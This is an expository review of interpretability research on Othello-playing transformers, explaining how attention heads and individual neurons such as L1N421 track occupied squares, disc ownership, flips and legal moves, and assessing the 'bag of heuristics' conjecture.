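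They tested the idea on Li and colleagues' other network, trained on about 132,000 championship games, using 1,000 games of random legal moves. The network's next move was legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time after 15 moves, which left enough errors to study. The higher the score R, the more often the move was legal. In games cut off after 15 to 22 moves, R was significantly higher for legal next moves than for illegal ones. A score based only on pairwise correlations gave a significant difference at just one length, 20 moves, so the conditional tests seem to add information. They also removed last-layer heads according to their scores. The network made more legal moves without the low-scoring heads than without the high-scoring ones.

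These results link the score to legal play but do not show that the graphs are correct. Rohekar and colleagues compare the graphs with the actual dependencies between moves only in worked examples. Heads with a clear structure could matter more for the prediction even if that structure were not causal. The derivation also treats the last layer's input vectors as independent noise, although the seven earlier layers have already mixed information between positions. Rohekar and colleagues say that attention captures only associations and that inferring causal links requires further assumptions.

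Their interpretation also requires attention to vary from game to game. In a perfectly alternating head, neighbouring positions attend to none of the same moves, so the graph would split into two groups, one per player. The graph would also be the same for every game of a given length. Since the scores do vary among games of equal length, attention in the last layer of the championship network must vary too. This is consistent with the stable patterns in the early layers of the synthetic network.

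### What attention maps leave out

A large attention weight does not imply a large effect. If the OV circuit turns what the head reads into a vector close to zero, even a weight of 0.57 has almost no effect. This may be the case for first-move heads.

Above layer 0, an attention map doesn't show which moves the information comes from either. By layer 4, the position of F4 contains both Black's move and a nearly complete representation of the board, which also draws on White's moves. A mine head in layer 4 therefore receives information about both players, even though it reads only the positions of one player's moves.

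Finding out what a head does often requires changing it. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained a network on both standard Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the outermost two flanked discs. Many move lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The researchers set the output of one component at a time to zero and measured how clearly a probe could still identify the game. In layer 4, removing one head reduced the probe's margin for the correct game by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head. The head passes on information about which rules apply, which a map of the positions it reads would not show.

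## What the attention heads write

A head's output to the residual stream depends on its OV circuit, the map W_O W_V. For each square, the heads have to convey whether there is a disc and whose it is. To convey whether there is a disc, they only have to pass on which tokens have appeared, because a played square never becomes empty again. Whose disc it is also depends on flips and on whose turn it is.

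The probe vectors that Lee and colleagues learned for the three states show the same division. The main axis of these vectors separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the second axis separates mine from theirs. This only mildly supports two separate mechanisms, since the geometry of the vectors varies with the fit of the probe. The heads' weights provide more direct evidence.

### Which squares are occupied

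Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights alone what a head in layer 0 writes when it reads a move. If eₘ is the embedding of move m, head h writes

PLAYEDₕ(m) = W_O W_V eₘ

multiplied by its attention weight. They compared this vector with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. If the heads broadcast that a square is taken, the two should point in opposite directions, and the average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was indeed −0.862. Two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The "empty" direction is therefore very close to a "not yet played" direction.

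The figure is slightly ambiguous because their formula takes a maximum over the heads. The values are negative, so a literal maximum picks the weakest match, and every head would write "not empty" at least this clearly. They may instead have meant the strongest match. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* fits the literal reading better. It reports that, for all eight heads in layer 0, the value each head can copy along a square's "empty" direction spikes only at the position where a player played on that square.

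Adding up these signals is enough to find the occupied squares. The signals vary in strength with the attention weights, but even a weak one is readable if the other tokens contribute almost nothing in that direction.

This explains why the probe's accuracy at telling empty from occupied squares rises from 76.8% before layer 0's attention heads to 98.9% after them. On a 64-square board, the average number of mistakes falls from about 15 to less than one.

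Nanda and colleagues also checked the mechanism on real activations. They took 4,569 partial games that included the move A4 and replaced that move with another, keeping the games legal. They then measured how much each layer 0 head's output changed the probe's probability that A4 was empty. Which heads mattered depended on who had played A4, as expected from the split into mine and theirs heads. Layer 0 suits this test because the heads' only input there is the tokens and their positions. In a deeper layer, changing a move would also change the provisional boards that the heads read.

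### The latest move and the moves before it

The note on blank cells traces the same computation in more detail and finds that the model handles the latest move differently. In the game where B3 is the thirtieth move, the heads mark B3 as occupied at later positions but contribute little at the move itself. The signal there comes mainly from L0N1442, a neuron in layer 0's MLP that is active only when B3 is the latest move. Another neuron, L0N1198, does the same for B5.

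The note finds one such detector for each of the 60 playable squares. A neuron counted as a detector if it pushed the reading for its square towards "not empty" more than 100 times as strongly as the average neuron in the layer, and made no large contribution at other positions in the game. The note uses 50 test games and checks the detectors by hand in 20 of them. The detectors' input comes almost entirely from the embedding of the latest move, and what the heads add has no recognisable pattern.

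It is unclear why the network needs these neurons, since the embedding could point directly in the "not empty" direction. The note suggests that the network may have enough spare capacity to store the information twice. The probe's 98.9% accuracy also shows that it can often recognise the latest move before the MLP has run. If it always missed that square, its error rate would be at least one in 64, or 1.6%, but it is only 1.1%. The detectors may therefore mostly convert existing information into the form that later layers use.

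Head 0.2 provides the main signal for the move before the latest one, and head 0.3 does so for the move before that. The note reports checks of head 0.2 in 20 further games and of head 0.3 in several. It only conjectures that the longer-range heads do the same for older moves. This is likely, since their OV circuits carry the right signal and their attention reaches back far enough, but nobody has traced their individual contributions. The checks also don't show that this is the network's only method of finding occupied squares.

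A network trained on a smaller 6×6 board uses a second method. The network has 8 layers, 8 heads per layer, 256 dimensions and about 6 million parameters, and its top choice is a legal move 99.97% of the time. One head in layer 2 specialises in one square next to the centre. Until a player moves there, the head mostly reads the first position in the move sequence and writes "empty". After that, it reads the position of that move and writes "not empty". The "empty" direction for this square accounts for more than half of the variance in the head's output.

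This head searches the move list for a particular token, while the heads of the original network have nearly the same attention pattern in every game. It also shows that a head that attends to the first move isn't necessarily idle. Its purpose is still unclear, because a probe can already identify the empty squares almost perfectly after layer 0's attention heads. Removing the head would show whether the network depends on it, but that test hasn't been done.

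Some evidence suggests that networks of this kind use the record of played moves. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) studied another 6×6 network and edited features of layer 0's MLP that detect the latest move or record earlier ones. Zhang concluded that such features drive the predictions. Because the edits target the MLP, they don't show which attention heads supplied the move history.

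### Why mine heads must invert colours

Ownership is more complicated because "mine" and "theirs" swap meaning after every move. Let s be +1 when a disc is theirs and −1 when it is mine. If a disc keeps its colour over k moves, its label at the current position t follows from its label k steps back:

sₜ = (−1)ᵏ sₜ₋ₖ

A head that reads an odd number of steps back therefore has to invert the label, and a head that reads an even number of steps back has to preserve it. If d is the direction "theirs minus mine" for a square and λ is a positive number, the OV circuit should satisfy

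W_O W_V d ≈ −λd for a mine head

W_O W_V d ≈ +λd for a theirs head

A head applies its single OV circuit to every position it reads. If it paid equal attention to odd and even steps, an unchanged disc would count as mine about half the time and as theirs the other half, and the contributions would largely cancel. The alternating attention patterns avoid this by splitting the work between two kinds of head.

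In the game C3, C4, C5, E2, F4, E5, for example, White plays C4, Black flips that disc with C5, and it stays black. Black moves next after E5, so C4 is "mine". The table gives C4's label at each earlier position where the square has a disc, and reuses the invented attention weights from before. This assumes that the network has already got those earlier boards right.

| Position read | Steps back | C4 at that position | Head and its weight | What it writes for C4 |
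|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 4 | theirs | theirs head, 0.14 | theirs |
| C5 | 3 | theirs | mine head, 0.29 | mine |
| E2 | 2 | mine | theirs head, 0.29 | mine |
| F4 | 1 | theirs | mine head, 0.57 | mine |

Only the oldest position gives the wrong answer, because it predates the flip. The others outweigh it by 1.15 to 0.14.

Layer 0 has no earlier boards to read, but the same rule still works because the disc a player has just placed is always "theirs" at its own position. A mine head turns it into "mine" and a theirs head leaves it as "theirs", which records who placed each disc. Hazineh and colleagues interpret the two kinds of head as tracking the discs that each player first placed. In the example, this record gives the right owner for all six placed discs except C4.

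The heads in layer 0 may also broadcast a guess about which discs each move flipped. In the first 6×6 network, the embedding of a move overlaps with the ownership directions of squares that the move could capture. This overlap doesn't come only from squares tending to have the same colour. A disc diagonally next to a corner often matches the corner disc, but playing there can never capture the corner, and the embedding reflects this. If the original network does the same, copying a move's embedding would also copy a rough estimate of what the move flipped. That could help explain why its board reading after layer 0 is already better than one based only on who placed each disc, although the layer's MLP also contributes.

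Heads in deeper layers also need to distinguish odd from even steps. In the 6×6 network, a probe could tell odd from even positions with 100% accuracy from layer 0's attention output to layer 6, so the information they need is still available. That network's training games contained no passes, but in the original network, a head that relied only on position would interpret labels from before a pass the wrong way round.

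### Averaging a disc's past colours

From layer 1 onwards, earlier positions contain provisional boards that the heads can combine. Under the "previous color circuit" hypothesis, the heads take a weighted average of each square's past colours. Recent moves count for more because attention falls with distance, and moves that flipped the disc count for more because they leave a stronger signal.

The amount that the heads add towards "theirs" for a square can be written roughly as

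Σₖ (−1)ᵏ aₖ (sₜ₋ₖ + β fₜ₋ₖ)

Here aₖ is the attention weight k steps back, f is 1 if the move at that position flipped the disc and 0 otherwise, and β is the extra strength of a flip. A disc that has just flipped is always theirs, so both terms in the brackets push in the same direction. The extra strength is useful because a disc's most recent flip determines its colour until it flips again. It also partly makes up for the fixed attention patterns.

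One traced case concerns D3 at position 19 of a game. Positions are counted from 0, so Black plays at even positions. Black's move at position 16 turned D3 black, and after layer 0 the network represents the flip at that position. At position 18 it still represents D3 as white. It does the same at the start of layer 1 at position 19, where white means "theirs" because White has just moved.

The attention heads in layer 1 then change this reading to black, or "mine". Direct attribution to individual heads and positions supports the idea that they do so by averaging, with position 16 counting most. Positions 18 and 16 are one and three steps back, so a single mine head can read both. With the invented weights of 0.57 for position 18 and 0.29 for position 16, the mistaken reading at position 18 would outweigh the one at position 16 if flips had no extra strength. If a flip makes the signal three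 times as strong (β = 2), position 16 contributes 0.87 for black against 0.57 for white from position 18, and the head correctly reads black.

The heads' "mine" reading gives D3's colour just before White's move at position 19, which turned the square white again. Layer 1's MLP then adds that D3 has flipped and is now "theirs". The reading has gone from "theirs" to "mine" and back. Reversals like this help explain why the board readings of single squares go up and down between layers.

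The example suggests that the heads estimate the previous board and the neurons apply the latest move. He et al. found a related case in their smaller network, where heads merge earlier boards with the current update. The heads can use provisional boards because evidence from the last ten or so moves helps correct errors in those boards.

### How well the averaging account fits

In a direct test of the account, the OV circuits largely treat the labels as it predicts. After passing through a mine or theirs head, the directions for mine, theirs and flipped mostly line up with ownership as expected, and the flipped direction has the largest effect on the colour that the head writes.

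The weights did not show one predicted pattern. A head that writes that a disc is mine was expected to also write that the disc has not just flipped, because every disc that the latest move flipped is now theirs. The prediction applied both when a mine head reads "theirs" and when a theirs head reads "mine".

The D3 example suggests the prediction was wrong. If the heads write the board as it was before the latest move, the discs they label "mine" are exactly the ones this move could have flipped. Marking them as "not flipped" would then be premature. This is only a possible explanation, but it means the mismatch isn't strong evidence against the circuit as a whole.

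A larger test over 64,000 games measured how much of the heads' output the account can explain. It reduced each attention layer's input to the mine, theirs and flipped directions plus the average residual stream. For all non-empty squares, it then compared the owners a linear probe read from the layer's output with those the probe read when the layer received its full input.

| Input kept | Agreement with the real attention output |
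|---|---|
| Mine, theirs, flipped and average stream | 0.818 |
| The same, for the best combinations of layer, position and square | up to 0.97 |
| Flipped direction only | 0.768 |

Each disc has only two possible owners, so guessing would agree about half the time if both were equally common. An agreement of 0.818 is clearly better, but nearly one disc in five is still read differently. The score measures how well the simplified input reproduces the real output, not how often either output gives the correct owner. It also doesn't test the averaging formula separately, because the layer's own weights still do the processing. The result does show that these few kinds of information account for much of what the heads write about ownership.

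Using only the flipped direction lowers the score by just five percentage points. This might suggest that the heads mainly copy each disc's colour from its last flip, but the flipped direction may also contain information about ownership, so the two can't be fully separated. The test also omitted the direction for a newly placed disc. Including it might raise the score, especially for discs that have never flipped.

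The agreement varied a lot with the layer, the move number and whether the square was on the rim or in the interior. The mine and theirs directions have a stronger effect on the rim. This makes sense, because a corner disc can never flip and any other rim disc can flip only along its edge. An interior disc can flip along four lines, so its last flip is more often the best guide to its colour.

The heads also seem to divide up the board. In the first four layers, different heads pass on the colours of flipped discs in different regions. Seven of the eight heads in layer 3 are mine heads, which read from the same turns, but they may not be redundant if each covers different squares.

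The previous color circuit is best treated as a rough approximation. It explains why the heads alternate, why a strong signal at a flipped disc is useful and how a layer can correct a mistaken board. But it gets a large share of readings wrong, and there are differences between layers and squares. This suggests that the heads use more information than the circuit includes or combine it in a more complicated way.

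### The previous board in a 6×6 network

The first of the two 6×6 networks provides another way to look for a previous board. In addition to probes for the current board, its investigation included probes for the board before the latest move and for the discs that this move captured. If both boards use the current player's labels, four rules connect them:

- A disc that was theirs stays theirs, because players cannot capture their own discs.
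- A disc that was mine becomes theirs if the latest move captured it.
- A disc that was mine stays mine if the latest move did not capture it.
- An empty square becomes theirs if the player has just moved there, and otherwise stays empty.

With +1 for theirs, −1 for mine and 0 for empty, all four rules fit in one equation:

new state = previous state + 2 × captured + placed

where "captured" and "placed" are 1 if the latest move did that to the square and 0 otherwise. For a captured disc this gives −1 + 2 = +1.

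The probes for the previous board were almost as accurate as those for the current one, so the inputs to the update rules can be read from the network's activations. This doesn't show that the network applies the rules. Since the equation also works backwards, a probe could reconstruct much of the previous board from the current board, the captured discs and the latest move. It might succeed even if no component used the previous board to compute the current one.

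Applying the rules move by move would also take about 31 layers for a game on this board, but the network has only 8, and the board can be read most accurately after about 5. The rules could at most describe how each layer updates a provisional board, as in the D3 example. One test would be to edit the previous-board direction just before an MLP layer and check whether the current board changes as the equation predicts.

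## One neuron's rule traced back to the input

In the D3 example, layer 1's MLP adds the flip caused by the latest move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) traces a similar change back to the list of moves. Its companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, shows the steps and is the most complete trace so far of how the original network computes who owns a disc.

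The trace concerns the square C4 at position 5 of "game 0", one of 50 test games. Positions count from 0, so position 5 is White's third move, A4. After layer 0, the probe gives "mine" and "theirs" roughly equal probabilities for C4. After layer 1, it correctly classifies C4 as "theirs".

The invented game C3, C4, D5, E2, B4, A4 reaches a position of this kind at the same point. Before White's last move, column 4 has black discs on B4, C4 and D4 and a white disc on E4. White then plays A4 and captures all three black discs, which become "theirs" because Black moves next.

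### From C4 to neuron L1N421

Direct attribution splits the reading of C4 after layer 1 into three parts. Positive numbers point towards "mine" and negative ones towards "theirs". Only the ratios between the numbers matter, because the scale of the probe direction is arbitrary.

| Source | Contribution to "C4 is mine" |
|---|---|
| Stream entering layer 1 | −0.0653 |
| Attention heads in layer 1 | 0.1932 |
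| MLP in layer 1 | −0.7668 |

The first number is close to zero, consistent with the undecided reading after layer 0. The heads push slightly towards "mine", and the MLP pushes about four times as hard towards "theirs". If A4 captured C4 in game 0, as it does in the invented game, then the heads supply the owner before the move and the MLP applies the flip, just as in the D3 example.

A few neurons supply much of the MLP's contribution. One of them, L1N421, accounts for about 37% of the change. Its output weights point away from "mine" on B4, C4 and D4, so it pushes all three squares towards "theirs" whenever it is active. Two more neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, account for about another 30%. They too are rarely active and push several squares below A4 towards "theirs".

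### What activates the neuron

The neuron's input can be split in the same way. The table compares game 0 with game 11, where B4 was still empty when A4 was played and L1N421 did not activate. The totals exclude the neuron's constant term.

| Input to L1N421 | Game 0, B4 occupied | Game 11, B4 empty |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the latest move and its position | 0.998 | 1.16 |
| Attention heads in layer 0 | 1.504 | 0.20 |
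| MLP in layer 0 | 1.121 | −0.58 |
| Attention heads in layer 1 | −0.081 | −0.305 |
| Total | 3.54 | 0.48 |

In game 0, most of the 1.121 from layer 0's MLP comes from L0N260, which detects A4 as the latest move. It is one of the 60 move detectors described in *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*. The encoding of A4 also activates L1N421 directly. The two signals carry the same information, and together they make up about 60% of L1N421's input from the residual stream entering layer 1.

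The note estimates that the rule accounts for 20–25% of the change in C4's reading, because L1N421 supplies about 37% of the change and about 60% of L1N421's input comes from A4 (0.37 × 0.60 ≈ 0.22).

The estimate divides up credit but doesn't predict what would happen without the A4 signal. A neuron responds nonlinearly, so losing 60% of its input could switch it off completely and remove the whole 37%. Lin and colleagues also did not try to interpret the largest input in game 0, the 1.504 that comes roughly equally from layer 0's heads.

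### When A4 captures something else

The rule so far, to push the squares below A4 towards "theirs" whenever A4 is the latest move, would sometimes be wrong. A4 can also be legal because it captures discs along row A or a diagonal, in which case B4 and C4 may be empty or remain "mine".

The simple rule would be wrong about at least one of these two squares in 13 of the 50 games. In six of them, B4 or C4 is empty. Othelloscope, a website that shows the activity of each neuron, shows that L1N421 is silent after A4 in exactly these six games. In the other seven, both squares are occupied but at least one is "mine", and the neuron is active anyway. The refined rule is therefore:

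If the latest move is A4 and B4 and C4 are both occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

The rule's conditions all concern which moves appear in the list, and that information is available very early. The rule doesn't check who owns any disc, and it doesn't need to check whether D4 is occupied, because D4 has a disc from the start. L1N421 can therefore estimate a flip without the finished previous board, which the network's depth makes unavailable.

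The rule makes mistakes because it doesn't check ownership. If White plays A4 and B4 stays black, C4 cannot be white, because White would then have flanked B4 and flipped it. So if B4 and C4 are both occupied and B4 is "mine", C4 must be "mine" too. In the seven games, C4 is always "mine", and B4 is "mine" in two. The neuron is therefore right about B4 in 42 of the 44 games in which it is active, and about C4 in 37. The note gives no such count for D4.

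### How an empty B4 blocks the neuron

In five of the six silent cases, B4 is empty and another neuron, L0N377, is active at A4 and strongly inhibits L1N421. L0N377 is active in only these five of the 50 games, and in all five A4 comes before B4 in the move list.

The encoding of A4 pushes L0N377 towards activity whether or not B4 is occupied, but the input from attention heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 depends on B4. If B4 appears earlier in the list, these heads copy a large negative signal from its position, which keeps L0N377 inactive, so L1N421 can respond to A4. If nobody has played B4 yet, the heads have no such signal to copy, so L0N377 becomes active and blocks L1N421.

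These are the three heads in layer 0 that are neither "mine" nor "theirs" heads. Lin and colleagues plotted head 0.4's negative signal, which comes from the content at B4's position. They checked the other two heads and found the same pattern.

Zhang found similar detectors in a network for 6×6 Othello. One dictionary feature from the layer 0 MLP is active only until someone plays either of two particular opening squares. Like L0N377, it represents the absence of certain moves from the move list.

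L0N377 may not be the only reason that L1N421 is inactive in game 11. In the table, L1N421's total input is about 3.06 lower than in game 0. The layer 0 MLP, which includes L0N377, accounts for 1.70 of this difference, and the layer 0 heads directly account for another 1.30. These heads may carry information about which squares are occupied straight to L1N421. However, the two games differ in many other moves, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to B4.

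A direct signal from the heads might also explain how the network checks C4. Lin and colleagues did not trace that check, and the evidence for it is weak because C4 is empty only in game 36. In that game, B4 is occupied and L0N377 is inactive, so something else must keep L1N421 from activating. That could be a general check for C4 or some other property of that position.

### Correcting the misfires

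In the seven games where the neuron pushes a square the wrong way, the probe still gives the right answer by layer 4. The table shows how the readings change. A reading counts as undecided unless "mine" or "theirs" has a probability above 0.8.

| Game | Position of A4 | Square | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | C4 | theirs after layer 1, undecided after 2, mine after 3 |
| 12 | 50 | C4 | theirs after layer 2, undecided after 3, mine after 4 |
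| 23 | 25 | B4 and C4 | theirs after layer 2, undecided after 3, mine after 4 |
| 26 | 11 | B4 | theirs after layer 0, undecided after 1 and 2, mine after 3 |
| 26 | 11 | C4 | undecided after layers 0 to 2, mine after 3 |
| 32 | 54 | C4 | undecided after layers 0 to 2, mine after 3 |
| 39 | 57 | C4 | theirs after layer 0, undecided after 1 and 2, mine after 3 |
| 47 | 40 | C4 | undecided after layer 0, mine after 1 |

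Lin and colleagues interpret these delays as a sign that the misfire causes an error that later layers correct. That is plausible for game 4, where the reading is wrong after layer 1 and later becomes correct. In game 47, however, C4 becomes "mine" in layer 1, so other components must outweigh L1N421 within that layer. In games 26 and 39, one square's reading is already wrong after layer 0, before L1N421 acts, and layer 1 as a whole moves that reading toward the correct one.

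The neuron therefore can't be the only cause of the delays. The note doesn't give layer-by-layer readings for the 37 games in which the rule works, so it's hard to say how much longer the seven take. It also doesn't identify the components that make the corrections.

### The "bag of heuristics" conjecture

Lin and colleagues conjecture that the network computes the whole board by adding up a very large number of rules like this one. Each rule would cover a small part of the board and be right often but not always, yet their sum would give the correct board. Their best guess is that the network's method is "just a bag of independent heuristics", although they can't rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm.

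From informal inspection, Lin and colleagues have the impression that rules in the heads and MLPs often cancel each other out. They point out that some of this happens in parallel, so it can be misleading to describe one rule as correcting another. Game 47 is a good example.

Lin and colleagues also suggest that the conjecture could explain the network's rare illegal moves. In an unusual position, the rules might add up to the wrong answer, which would not happen with an exact algorithm. They did not check whether the illegal moves occur in such positions.

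The trace shows that at least one rule of the proposed kind exists. It provides much less evidence about how common such rules are, partly because of how Lin and colleagues chose the example. They picked the earliest position in game 0 where the reading of a square (almost) changed between layers, then followed a neuron with an especially large effect. This is a sensible way to find a mechanism, but it favours cases where a single neuron matters a lot. Even in this case, the rule accounts for less than a quarter of the change. Other squares might depend on hundreds of small contributions without any recognisable rule.

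The agreement with all 50 games is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lin and colleagues added the conditions on B4 and C4 after seeing in which of these games the neuron stayed silent, so the games don't test the rule independently. New games would, especially ones with C4 empty and B4 occupied. Switching off L0N377 when B4 is empty would show whether that neuron keeps L1N421 silent.

L1N421 doesn't detect whether A4 flanks anything in column 4. Every legal move flanks something, but in all seven misfires A4 captured nothing in that column. Cao and colleagues therefore overstate the neuron's precision when they describe the result as a circuit for the flanking rule, in which a neuron is active after a flanking move and flips the opponent's discs.

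A second neuron appears to handle flips along one line. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* traces the flip of D3 in the earlier example to L1N1411, whose weights suggest that it responds to captures along the diagonal from H7, G6 or F5 up to C2. However, a broader test in the same paper kept only the neurons that matched a general set of flipping rules, and this mostly did no better than removing all the neurons.

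### Would general rules be cheaper?

L1N421's capture rule works in only one part of the board, because its output weights always point to B4, C4 and D4. The same rule one column to the left would need another neuron with weights for A3, B3, C3 and D3. A person learns one capture rule and applies it everywhere, but a commenter on Lin and colleagues' post doubts that a general rule would be any simpler for a transformer.

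The commenter argues that the network has to check every part of the board in either case. With a rule about relative positions, it would still have to repeat the check for every place where the pattern could occur, all within one pass through the layers. The total number of checks would be the number of general rules times the number of places where each applies, which isn't obviously fewer than with a separate rule for each place.

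The architecture strengthens this argument. A transformer reuses its weights at every position in the move list, but the vector at each position contains the whole board. The transformer has no built-in operation for shifting a pattern from column 4 to column 3. Lee and colleagues found shared structure in the stored board, but it is not known to help with such shifts.

Separate rules would also fit in the network. The 60 playable squares give 304 combinations of a square and a direction in which a move there could capture pieces. One neuron for each would take up about 15% of the 2,048 neurons in a single MLP layer. Even three per combination, like the three that push down column 4 after A4, would take up less than half. This rough count leaves out neurons like L0N377 and any further rules for correcting mistakes, but it shows that the network has little need to save neurons.

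Lin and colleagues worry that the network is much too large for the task and so has room to memorise many heuristics. They suggest training networks of different sizes to see whether a smaller one would have to learn a more compact method.

Another commenter questions the contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. A circuit that adds two numbers in a few parallel steps also consists of many small local operations, none of which looks like addition. A program that checks legal moves with nested loops would look similar if it ran all its checks at once. On this view, the network could still have a proper algorithm if a short description generates all the local rules.

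This makes the disagreement more precise. If most of the 304 combinations had a neuron with the same kind of conditions as L1N421, one sentence could describe them all, and the "bag" would be quite orderly. That wouldn't be possible if each line had its own mix of overlapping rules and exceptions. The trace covers only one line, so it can't show which is the case. The overlap between L1N421, L1N1845 and L1N865 suggests that the rules are somewhat untidy, but their exact conditions could still follow a pattern that repeats across the board.

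To test the role of the architecture, one commenter in the discussion suggests training a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, with one patch per square. It would apply the same weights to every square, which could make a general rule easier to implement. Another participant guesses that such a network would learn an exact algorithm if it received the current board, because it would not have to work through up to 60 moves in a few layers.

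A second version of the proposal would show the network a kind of video of only where each move took place. The network would still have to work out the flips in a limited number of layers, but it could share weights between squares. If it learned general rules, the lack of weight sharing would be a likely reason that Othello-GPT's rules are local. If it still learned a separate rule for each place on the board, the limited depth or the training process would be a better explanation.

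## Surveys of all neurons: legal-move patterns, rules and move number

L1N421 is one of 16,384 neurons. To find out how common such rules are, researchers have run the network on thousands of games, recorded when each neuron is active, and searched automatically for a description of the board that matches its activity. Most matches concern the second half of the network's task, turning a board into legal moves.

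### Scoring one neuron

Before any survey, a researcher inspected neuron L5N1393 by hand over 50 games, or about 3,000 moves. In the 30 positions where the neuron was most active, D1 was always theirs and E2 was always mine. Its input weights suggest a third condition, that C0 is empty. Together, these conditions make C0 a legal move along a diagonal, and the neuron's output weights strongly raise the score for C0.

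To measure the match, we can treat the neuron as a classifier. Whenever its activation is above a chosen threshold, it counts as predicting that the pattern is present. Precision is the share of these predictions that are right, and recall is the share of positions with the pattern in which the neuron is active. F1, the measure reported earlier for the flip probes, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

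Suppose 500 of 10,000 positions contain the pattern, and the neuron is active in 400 positions, 380 of which contain it. Its precision is then 0.95, its recall 0.76 and its F1 0.84. An F1 above 0.99 means at most about two mistakes, counting false positives and misses together, for every 100 correct detections. An F1 above 0.9 means at most about 22.

The result depends on the threshold. Nearly all of L5N1393's high activations occur when the pattern is present, but its activation is negative in many other positions with the same pattern. A high threshold would give good precision but poor recall. The neuron may also depend on an unidentified condition. Its output slightly raises the score for D1, which is odd because D1 is occupied whenever the pattern is present. Other components may keep D1's score low enough that this doesn't matter.

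### Which board patterns have a neuron

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin and colleagues scored neurons against every board pattern and had to allow for neurons that respond to several. For example, C0 can be legal along the same diagonal because E2 is mine, or because E2 is theirs and F3 is mine, and so on up to H5. A neuron that responds to all of these patterns would have low precision for any one of them.

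Lin and colleagues therefore scored each neuron against a union of patterns. To match well, a neuron must be active for nearly every instance of each pattern in the union and rarely active when none is present. A neuron that is active at every move would match the union of all patterns on the board, since there is nearly always some legal move. To exclude such neurons, they kept only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal.

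On 60,000 boards, 610 neurons had an F1 above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all board patterns. Including all neurons with an F1 above 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%. Layers 0 to 2 contained few pattern neurons.

The true coverage may be higher. Lin and colleagues give a total of 1,036 patterns, which is the number of straight lines of three to eight squares, counted separately from each end. But 76 of these lines start on one of the four centre squares, where nobody can play, so only 960 patterns can make a move legal, an average of 16 for each playable square. If the percentages use 1,036 as the denominator, the two coverage figures correspond to about 81% and 98% of those 960.

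The trace of L1N421 did not show whether the network's local rules follow a common scheme. The high coverage suggests that the rules for legal moves do. Hundreds of neurons fit the same pattern, in which each neuron is specific to one square and is active when one of certain lines makes that square legal.

The evidence is weaker for the longest patterns. Sixty thousand boards come from only about a thousand full games, and few boards have a line of six opposing discs between an empty corner and the player's own disc in another corner. The recall for such a pattern may depend on a few positions.

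### Neurons that follow the move number

Lin and colleagues also found "clock neurons", whose activity depends more on how many moves the players have made than on which moves they were. For example, L0N18 is active in particular phases of the game. There is some evidence that these neurons respond to the position encoding, which contains the move number.

The move number helps to predict legal moves because discs spread outwards from the centre. Nobody can play in the top left corner within the first five moves, and a random game is very unlikely to reach it soon afterwards. Corners and edges are more likely to be legal later, though perhaps not in the last few moves, when most of them are already full. Lin and colleagues suggest that clock neurons raise or lower the scores of moves accordingly. These neurons could also support the shortcuts that seem to help late in the game. No one has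 yet traced how later components use them.

Zhang found a related signal in a 6×6 network after splitting its activations into dictionary features. These are directions that a second network learns so that it can rebuild the activations from a few of them at a time. One feature in layer 1 is active when the board has at least 28 discs and there are fewer than three legal moves. Its activation grows towards the end of the game, from 0.9 at step 27 to 11.0 at step 32, but it depends on the number of legal moves as well as the move number.

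### Describing a neuron with a decision tree

A search through board patterns can only find neurons that match one of those patterns. Singh and colleagues used a method that also allows other combinations of conditions. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from 320 yes/no inputs. Three inputs per square give its state (mine, theirs or empty), 64 give the latest move, and 64 give the discs that move flipped.

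The tree sorts positions by testing one input at a time. At each branch, training picks the input that best separates high activations from low ones. After at most four tests, a position reaches a leaf, and the tree predicts the average activation of the training positions in that leaf. Singh and colleagues used 6,000 games and required at least 50 positions per leaf to avoid rules that fit only a few odd cases. In a separate check, they used deeper trees to predict only whether a neuron was on or off, and larger training sets of up to 30,000 games brought little improvement.

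An invented tree for a neuron like L5N1393 could have these six leaves:

| Tests on the way to the leaf | Average activation | Group |
|---|---|---|
| D1 is not theirs | 0.0 | off |
| D1 is theirs, C0 is not empty | 0.0 | off |
| D1 is theirs, C0 is empty, E2 is theirs, F3 is mine | 1.6 | on |
| D1 is theirs, C0 is empty, E2 is theirs, F3 is not mine | 0.2 | off |
| D1 is theirs, C0 is empty, E2 is not theirs, E2 is empty | 0.1 | off |
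| D1 is theirs, C0 is empty, E2 is not theirs, E2 is not empty | 2.0 | on |

To turn the tree into a logical rule, Singh and colleagues divide the leaves into "on" and "off" with Otsu's threshold, the cut that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. The tests leading to an "on" leaf form an AND, and an OR connects the different "on" leaves. They then simplify the conditions. If E2 is neither theirs nor empty, it must be mine, so the example becomes:

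(C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine) OR (C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 theirs AND F3 mine)

This is the same OR of ANDs that describes legal moves, except that it covers only one square and one direction.

### How well the trees fit

For regression trees, Singh and colleagues measure the fit by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

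Here a is the actual activation, â is the tree's prediction and ā is the neuron's average activation. In layer 5, R² exceeded 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. Even for these neurons, the tree may leave up to 30% of the variation unexplained.

R² can be stricter than an F1 score for whether a neuron is on or off. If a neuron's activation varies between 1 and 3 when a pattern is present and is zero otherwise, an on/off classifier can match it perfectly, but a tree whose only input is whether the pattern is present cannot predict the differences in strength. The 913 neurons and Lin and colleagues' 610 are therefore not two estimates of the same number.

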